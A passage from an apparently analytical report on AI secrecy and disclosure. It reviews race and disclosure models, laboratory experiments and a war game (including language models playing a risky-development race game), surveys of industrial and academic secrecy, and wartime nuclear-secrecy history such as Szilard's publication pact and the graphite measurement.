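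Developers also have reasons to publish that have little to do with impressing investors. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists recruitment, because researchers like to publish and build reputations, as well as prestige and the chance to compare in-house work with outside standards. Publishing can also block a patent. Scott Baker and Claudio Mezzetti, in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005), consider a firm that publishes partial results so that a rival must invent something more advanced to earn a patent, which can prolong a race the firm was about to lose. James Anton and Dennis Yao, in *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), study an inventor who can impress a competitor by disclosing part of an invention, but who also gives the competitor something to copy by doing so. In their model, inventors keep large advances mostly secret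 when patent protection is weak.

A company can get many of these benefits by publishing test scores, which show capability, while keeping its training procedure secret. This lowers the risk of copying, which comes mostly from revealing methods. Blocking a patent is an exception, because it requires publishing technical detail.

### Fear of being scooped

A group that means to publish must also decide when. Suppose a result is worth 100 if a laboratory publishes it today and gains 10 for each month of further work, but becomes worthless if a rival publishes it first. If the monthly risk of a rival publishing first is h, the expected value of waiting t months is (100 + 10t) × e^(−ht), and the best wait is 1/h − 10 months. At a risk of 5% a month, the laboratory should work for another ten months. At 8% it should wait two and a half months, and at 10% or more it should publish at once.

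The risk h depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation. If each expects the other to publish early, both hurry and publish worse work than if they had waited. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti, 2017) models this problem. Two researchers have breakthroughs at random times, neither sees the other's, and each decides how long to let an idea mature before publishing it to claim priority. Improvements in finding ideas and in developing them have contrasting effects on the quality of what researchers publish. Faster discovery makes it more likely that a silent rival already has a breakthrough, which is a reason to hurry.

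Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), model competitors whose hidden work keeps improving until one of them acts. In the equilibria studied, competitors wait longer on average than they would if they could see each other's progress. A group that can't see a rival catching up may fear it but has nothing definite to react to. By this logic, secrecy slows publication that is already under way, and news of a rival's progress can set off a rush to publish.

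These models fit results whose value lies in credit or patents. A company that profits from using a secret method loses its advantage if a rival publishes the method, but publishing first wouldn't prevent that loss. The risk of being scooped is instead a reason for the company to use the method quickly.

Delaying publication can also give developers time to fix a flaw. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe how computer security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Hall and colleagues stress that the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so an attacker may find it independently. The same procedure suits an AI result that exposes a weakness someone can fix. It is less useful for a training method that makes models more capable, because there is nothing to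 repair.

### One publisher is enough

Several groups often hold the same result, and any one of them can make it public. If ten groups each publish with a probability of 10%, independently of each other, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the result comes out 65% of the time. If one group decides never to publish, the chance of publication falls only to 61%. If all ten halve their probability to 5%, it falls to 40%.

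Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that harmful work can be published even when every group wants only what is best for everyone. In their model, each group estimates the value of an action with some independent random error and acts if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group decides the outcome. Suppose publishing has a true value of −1, meaning it does harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly publish about 16% of the time, and at least one of five groups would do so about 58% of the time.

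One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

A careful group can correct for the curse by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour of publishing. In one example, the true value of publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and it varies as much as the groups' errors in estimating it. If there are two groups, each should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a group could hold a real or imagined majority vote among all those able to act, or defer to an existing law or custom.

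Secrecy makes all of these remedies harder to apply, because a group needs to know roughly how many others have the result, and those others may be hiding it. Asking them could reveal it. An imagined vote avoids asking, but a laboratory that is wrong about who else has the result will also be guessing at their votes.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that a principle of conformity might have stopped the mavericks behind many advances that people now value. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that a bias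 towards acting alone did some good. Neither reply establishes that restraint would have been better on balance. The arithmetic holds either way, but it assumes that groups judge independently. If researchers at ten laboratories share the same training and read the same papers, their mistakes will often coincide, and the ten may behave more like three or four.

### Openness and the option to pause

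In his paper on openness, Bostrom considers what would be best for the world, whereas most disclosure models analyze what is best for the firm. He worries mainly about the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead cannot. If everyone publishes algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so leads shrink and the leader can no longer pause without being overtaken. It also can't adopt safety measures that make its system slower without risking its lead.

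This reasoning applies more to some disclosures than to others. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and a project's goals. He is more divided about revealing capability levels, which would help governments and the public prepare but might also intensify the race. His concern about the race relies on the 2013 race model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the model's result holds only in decisive races. Their finding weakens the case for hiding capabilities more than the case for hiding methods.

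Publishing many years before the dangerous stage does little harm, because the information would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore be open now and close later. But as Bostrom notes, openness that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits, and the hope of sharing is one of the best reasons for openness.

Critics object that closed development would leave a few companies or governments with enormous power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called this fear justified and widespread. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that proprietary systems that control what people see are a greater near-term danger than misuse of open ones. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he gives more weight to losing the option to pause because he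 is concerned above all with risks to humanity's long-term survival. Someone who thinks a safe monopoly is nearly as bad as an accident could accept his whole analysis and still favour openness.

The argument for withholding also applies mainly to leaders. A leading laboratory that publishes its methods shortens its own lead. The leader learns little from the publications of a laboratory well behind it, although they may help others further back. Advice to withhold therefore makes most sense for a group that knows it is ahead, which is hard to determine when other groups hide their progress.

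### Trading knowledge for restraint

Instead of publishing its knowledge for everyone and asking nothing in return, a leader could share it with one rival in return for a promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a deal between two states. Each can do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery will be a breakthrough that gives the state that makes it a large, lasting advantage.

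Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays constant. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and accidents are less frequent because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

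When the stakes are high, a sharing deal between a leading state and a laggard can work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the states can make a deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it.

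Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard out of the race when payments would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

Stafford and Trager also examine whether the deal holds when one side can keep secrets. In one version the laggard can do research that the leader can't see, and in another the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Deals are still possible in both versions under some conditions. For example, the laggard is less tempted to do hidden research when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. A leader whose discoveries are hidden can promise to hand over one item at regular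 intervals. But each version hides information from only one side, and two secretive powers would face both problems at once.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Other states objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed and that one historian, Dane Swango, doubts that the United States saw the treaty as a trade.

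The main objection is that shared knowledge may help the laggard build what it promised not to build. Some of the cited studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Others suggest that membership of the nuclear treaty made this less likely, and that the prospect of help persuaded states to join. The problem looks worse for AI. In the model, every discovery is a step towards the same breakthrough, so each one the leader shares brings the laggard closer to it. A pact would need some way to separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge, and that line is less clear for AI than the nuclear treaty's line between reactors and bombs.

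### A rule for deciding

These models suggest a rough rule for a group with an unpublished result. It should publish if

G + (1 − q) × D × (b − h) > 0,

adding up the second part over all rivals. The group must estimate five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | What affects the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a rival already has the result | How obvious the idea is, and how much the rival's silence reveals |
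| D | Months until a rival without it would get it anyway | The rival's skill, and the chance that someone else publishes or leaks it |
| b | Benefit of each month of earlier spread | Better safety work, improvements by others, rivals who give up |
| h | Harm of each month of earlier spread | A lost lead, misuse, rivals who speed up |
| G | Gain from the act of publishing | Credit, recruits, investors, a blocked patent |

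If rivals almost certainly have the result already (high q) or will soon get it (low D), publishing does little good or harm by spreading it, and the choice depends on the group's private gain. A laboratory that says its rivals already have the result may be right, but the claim is also convenient for anyone who wants credit for the work.

Suppose that a laboratory has one rival, which would need 12 months to find a result if it does not already have it. Each month that publishing saves the rival does the laboratory 1 unit of net harm, and publishing brings 5 units of benefit in credit and recruits. The laboratory should then publish if q, the probability that the rival already has the result, is above about 58%. Because the idea is fairly obvious, the laboratory puts q at 75% before considering the rival's silence. If it thinks that a rival with the result would stay silent 90% of the time,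 the silence lowers q only to 73%. The expected harm is then 3.2, and the laboratory should publish. If it thinks that such a rival would stay silent only 20% of the time, q falls to 38%, the expected harm is 7.5, and it should withhold. The laboratory sees the same silence in both cases, so the choice depends on how likely it thinks such a rival is to stay silent.

The rule treats rivals separately because publishing a result helps those who lack it, even if another rival already has it. Misuse can work differently, since one reckless group may be enough to cause the harm. The estimates also depend on what the group releases, because test scores, methods and weights have different values of b and h. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, which developers open only as they demonstrate safety.

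Because a group can't undo publication but can still publish a withheld result later, waiting is usually better when the advantages and disadvantages of publishing nearly balance, unless a rival is likely to publish first and take the credit.

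## Experiments, war games and surveys

The race models make assumptions about how players respond to a rival's progress, and the disclosure models assume that outsiders draw sensible conclusions from silence. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions in experiments with paid volunteers. Others have run war games about AI or surveyed firms and scientists about what they keep secret and for how long.

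### A race in which both sides could see the score

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

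Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The screen showed each player the rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and position. It hid only the rival's current choice. In terms of the race models, all capabilities were public. The experiment can therefore show how people react to a rival whose progress they can see, but not whether hiding that progress would make them more careful.

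Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people. The data supported none of their main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved.

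The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The middle columns below give a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe step against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
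| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Against a cautious rival, one Unsafe step wins the whole prize, and one such step in nine rounds carries little risk even at the highest maximum. Players who could see they were level with their rival knew that one Unsafe step would put them ahead. A player who couldn't see the rival's position would have to guess how many Unsafe steps it would take to win, and might take extra ones to be sure or give up on winning. Adding a group of players who can't see their rival's position would test this directly.

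The data were also explored afterwards. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead taking more risk.

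How players reacted to a rival's last move still matters for secrecy, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on firms seeing and responding to each other's moves. In the experiment, players were also more likely to switch to Safe after the rival had chosen it, so seeing a rival's choices may spread caution as well as risk-taking. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it. In the race models a disaster harms everyone, so a laggard has a reason to hold back that these volunteers didn't have.

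### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to AI language models. They recorded 60 players' races for each of seven commercial models and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. Before each choice, the models received the state of the race, as the people had. Only the rival's current choice was hidden.

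People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but the rival's last move, by far the best predictor of a person's next move, barely helped predict the model's.

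The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Pham and colleagues told some models how the executive they were playing felt about risk, on a six-level scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of only one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and correctly updated it after a move only 22% of the time. The commercial models may do much better, but the published audit doesn't cover them.

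A government that used language models to predict how a foreign laboratory would respond to a hidden lead could therefore get almost any answer it wanted by changing the model or the prompt. Pham and colleagues warn that the game leaves out uncertainty about real capabilities.

### How people read silence

The argument that silence should unravel depends on people assuming the worst about whatever a group withholds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender learned a quality score and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the score. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

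Senders reported good scores and hid bad ones, so silence was a sign of a bad score. Many receivers underestimated how bad the hidden scores were. Senders predicted receivers' guesses fairly accurately, and those who expected receivers to be trusting hid more.

If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and receivers treat a silent sender as a 0.4, every sender below 0.4 gains by staying silent, and silent senders actually average 0.2. If receivers later learned the true scores, they would lower their guesses, and more senders would benefit from reporting. In the experiment, receivers often stayed too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. In a 2015 version of the study, Jin and colleagues also found that receivers drew better conclusions when told how often senders disclosed each score.

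When an AI company decides not to release a disappointing model, outsiders rarely learn how it performed. They also can't calculate what share of weak results companies disclose, because they can't count the hidden ones. Observers could therefore keep misjudging undisclosed results for years.

The experiment gives less guidance about rivals who hide good results. Its senders always knew their score, could report it at no cost and wanted to look as good as possible, so their silence was very informative. A foreign laboratory may meet none of these conditions, so a cautious reaction to its silence could be reasonable even though the same reaction lost money in the experiment.

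### When contestants share unfinished work

Secrecy also affects how people do research. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, studied this with a real programming contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The task was in computational biology, and a computer scored every entry. The contest ran for two weeks, according to *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), a blogger's notes on a talk by one of the researchers.

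The 733 participants were randomly divided into three groups matched for skill. In one group, contestants could see each other's entries during the contest. In another, nobody saw anyone else's work until the end. The third combined the two rules.

Early sharing made the work more efficient, but contestants tried fewer approaches. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of experiments on innovation policy, reports that many contestants studied their rivals' entries and that scores rose smoothly until they clustered near the best result. When disclosure came only at the end, more people entered, and they worked harder and experimented more independently, although much of the effort went into weaker ideas. The Lab concludes that early disclosure is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and late disclosure when nobody has one.

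If the same holds for AI, a laboratory will find it harder to guess a secretive rival's progress from its own. Laboratories that read each other's work tend to try the same approaches, so one that is stuck can suspect that the others are too. A laboratory working alone is more likely to have tried a different approach, which may have failed or put it well ahead.

The organisers assigned contestants to disclosure rules at random, so the contest is good evidence about the effects of disclosure. It provides little evidence about whether people would choose to disclose, because contestants had no choice. The contest also lasted only two weeks and had a clear score, so contestants always knew how good a rival's visible entry was. Companies that share a training method, by contrast, may disagree for months about whether it works.

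### Theft and deception in *Intelligence Rising*

War games let players choose what to keep secret. In *Intelligence Rising*, the exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, two teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. All teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's. A team may also keep a policy or research project secret, and the facilitator then works out the result privately.

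The study describes how often things happened in words, without counts:

| Event | How often the facilitators saw it |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| Public promises that a team broke in private | In most games |
| Agreements to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly | In a few games |
| Cheating on those agreements | Common, usually by at least one team |
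| A team choosing to delay its most advanced AI over safety concerns | Never |

Theft often came late and changed the outcome. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one alliance to lead in AI research while the other led in hacking. The alliance that led in hacking would then steal the other's research in the last turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players who had not secured their systems were frequently caught unawares. This is the study's closest evidence of how far teams misjudged their rivals, since it doesn't record what they believed about each other's progress.

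The games offer mixed evidence on whether openness helps. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing, which fits the 2013 race model's finding that visibility among rivals can be dangerous. But the facilitators also thought that building up armed forces openly was sometimes less destabilising than building up hacking power, which teams could do in secret. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison, since nobody assigned some games to openness and others to secrecy.

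The designers built much of this behaviour into the game. Teams collect hacking power as a resource, and a large enough advantage in it can win the game. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. Being asked privately makes players more likely to consider cheating than if they had to think of it themselves. Such rules make sense because a game without spies would teach players nothing about security, and one purpose of *Intelligence Rising* is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

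The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the results. They filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Most players were Europeans or Americans, many already interested in AI risk. The players' backgrounds matter most for the finding that Chinese companies deceived their government less often than American companies deceived theirs, which may mainly reflect how Western players imagine China.

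The players' choices are still somewhat informative, because at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. A planner could use the games to find ways an agreement could fail, such as a treaty collapsing because one side steals the other's model just before the end.

### How long firms say their secrets last

Unlike players in the games, firms that respond to surveys have real secrets and rivals. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Manufacturing processes tended to leak more slowly than products, which rivals can buy and take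 apart.

These leaks were much faster than those in Grimes's model of conspiracies. If a secret has the same chance of leaking every month and lasts 12 to 18 months on average, the chance that it gets out within a year is about 49% to 63%. At Grimes's rates, the chance is at most about 20% for a company with 1,000 informed employees. But Grimes looked at exposure to the public, while Mansfield looked at whether rivals knew. Rivals may know a secret long before the public does, because competitors hire each other's staff, share suppliers and have no reason to announce what they learn.

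Training an AI model and preparing it for release can each take only months. At the pace Mansfield found, with leaks taking up to 18 months, a company could finish a project and release the result before its rivals learned of the decision to start it. AI companies may leak faster than the manufacturers of the 1980s, but his figures don't show whether they do. The figures probably overstate how long secrets last, since a firm can't report a leak it never discovered.

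Firms continue to rely on secrecy despite the leaks. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994. On average, respondents said that secrecy had been effective in protecting about 51% of their product innovations, compared with about 35% for patents. For new processes, the figures were about 51% and 23%. A training method resembles a process because customers use the resulting model without seeing how the company made it. But the survey counted secrecy as effective if it helped a firm profit from an invention, so a secret that held for one profitable year could count as a success.

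### What scientists withhold

Academic scientists keep secrets too, even though their careers depend on publishing. In *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*, Eric Campbell and colleagues (2002) asked geneticists at American universities about requests for data or materials behind published work. Of those who had made such requests in the previous three years, 47% had been refused at least once, but only 12% of geneticists admitted to refusing a request. A few people may account for many of the refusals, but respondents may also be more willing to report other people's secrecy than their own. Surveys of AI companies would face the same problem, probably more severely.

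Commercial ties seem to increase delays in publishing. David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 university researchers for *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997). About 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months at least once in three years, for reasons that included patent applications, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. Delays were more common among researchers who worked with industry or were commercialising their results. The survey can't show that industry caused the delays, since companies may prefer to fund work that is worth keeping secret.

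Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked what they think people should do. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A majority, 59%, agreed that institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Supporting a review doesn't commit anyone to withholding a result. The survey also took place in 2019, when leading companies published far more about their methods than they do now.

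The more recent interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* collected forecasts of what companies would keep in house, which few outsiders could check. In a survey like Mansfield's, researchers would instead ask AI companies when they first learned of particular advances by their rivals, and compare the answers with the dates of those advances. Companies might answer such questions about obsolete models, since the answers would no longer reveal much.

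## Historical cases: nuclear fission, cryptography and biological weapons

Archives, memoirs and defectors have revealed how several large scientific secrets began and ended. Physicists tried to hide the possibility of an atomic bomb from Germany, British and American intelligence agencies withheld discoveries in cryptography, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. These cases show who found out, how long it took and what rivals believed in the meantime, but because all of these secrets came out, they can't be used to estimate what share of secrets come out.

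### Szilard's campaign for silence

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. Otto Hahn discovered it in Germany in December 1938 and published almost at once. If each split released more than one new neutron on average, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about such chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject before Germany saw its importance.

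In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

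The Columbia physicists had by then estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back the group's papers, and Szilard's friends sent a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its results.

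In April, Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and as far as his group knew, only two refugees were behind it. The group expected someone else to publish first, and being second could have cost it funding for work on nuclear power. A mistaken news release had also led the group to believe that the Washington group had already announced the main result. On 22 April, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

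Szilard had argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join the pact, because the Americans could read French results while withholding their own. This threat was weak because Joliot-Curie's group could do the experiments itself. One refusal was enough to end the pact, as in the models where any one of several groups can publish.

Even a successful pact might not have hidden much for long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Measuring how many neutrons fission releases was harder, and Weart found only the Paris and Columbia groups doing it. Those two laboratories could perhaps have kept the number secret for some months, but other physicists would still have thought of a chain reaction.

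### Censorship without the government

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications that would have established their reputations. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs.

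On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's unpublished recipe, but according to Weart they hadn't seen the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a review committee under the National Research Council, and the protests helped him. Journal editors agreed to send him papers on fission, and his committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others privately. Breit offered authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, so withholding a paper would only delay their credit. Within a few weeks he had closed off American fission research, with no government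 participation.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls this self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). It got physicists used to security review, which civilian officials and then the army took over by 1943.

Other countries still found some of the withheld ideas. By Ord's dates, German physicists thought of the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after the Americans, and the British did so in early 1941. The German date is only a month after the Berkeley letter, so the letter may have helped them. Soviet physicists overlooked the letter until 1943, when spies told them about plutonium and they went back to read it.

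The size of a bomb was probably a more valuable secret. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of the minimum amount of uranium needed, between 13 and 44 tons. The following February, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would need only a pound or two. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb look practical, and they sent it to the British government in secret. Peierls later wrote, as quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), that the Germans never made a careful estimate and so tended to overestimate the size of a weapon. The American programme also missed the fast-neutron approach for two years, until the British explained it, which shows that even well-staffed groups can overlook an idea that seems simple afterwards.

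### The graphite measurement

A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, which was low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist they had taken their earlier dispute to, sided with Szilard.

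In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, gives the traditional account that this error left Germany dependent on heavy water from occupied Norway, where the Allies attacked the supply. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

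Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through graphite, and both used too low a figure for how strongly carbon scatters them. This inflated their absorption figures by about a fifth. Correcting it leaves a large difference between the German and American materials:

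| Material | Absorption measured during the war (millibarns) | Corrected absorption | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Purer American graphite (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Reactor-grade American graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 to 7.5 | 3.2 | 0 |

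Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can keep a reactor from working. Bothe was wrong about carbon itself, but German graphite was impractical, as he thought. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority.

If Park and colleagues are right, publishing Fermi's number would probably have changed little. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had already predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in April 1941, and the army mentioned it in a February 1942 review but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany had also lost its American petroleum coke in January 1940. The best argument for Weart's view is the timing. Fermi's figure would have appeared before Bothe's experiment and might have led the Germans to look for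 impurities sooner. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, summarises a longer study by Katja Grace, who concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

### How missing papers warned Moscow

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, according to the science news site Scientific Russia. He had helped discover that uranium can split without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* had reported that discovery in 1940, according to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about old scientific papers. Flerov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.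 Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, two years earlier.

Flerov could learn something from the missing papers because they had stopped suddenly in a busy field, whereas silence usually tells an outsider little. But the war might instead have moved physicists to radar and other work. Suppose he had put the chance of a bomb project at 20%, and thought the journals were certain to go silent if there was one and 30% likely to if there wasn't. The missing papers would then have raised his estimate to about 45%. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on one active subject would give its rivals a similar clue.

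The censorship was also public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

Flerov's letter may get more credit than it deserves, because Soviet spies had reached the same conclusion earlier. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study in September 1941. Openly published research had also helped the Soviets. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged military use of atomic energy on the basis of research papers mostly published abroad.

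### A secret kept from Germany but not from the Soviet Union

The American bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. German and Japanese spies seem to have learned little about it, but the Soviet Union obtained thousands of pages about it. Soviet physicists had calculated that a reactor would need enriched uranium. They found a working design only after spies reported in 1943 that the Allies were using natural uranium. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass supplied details of the plutonium bomb. According to Ord, estimates often put the time this spying saved the Soviet Union at one to two years.

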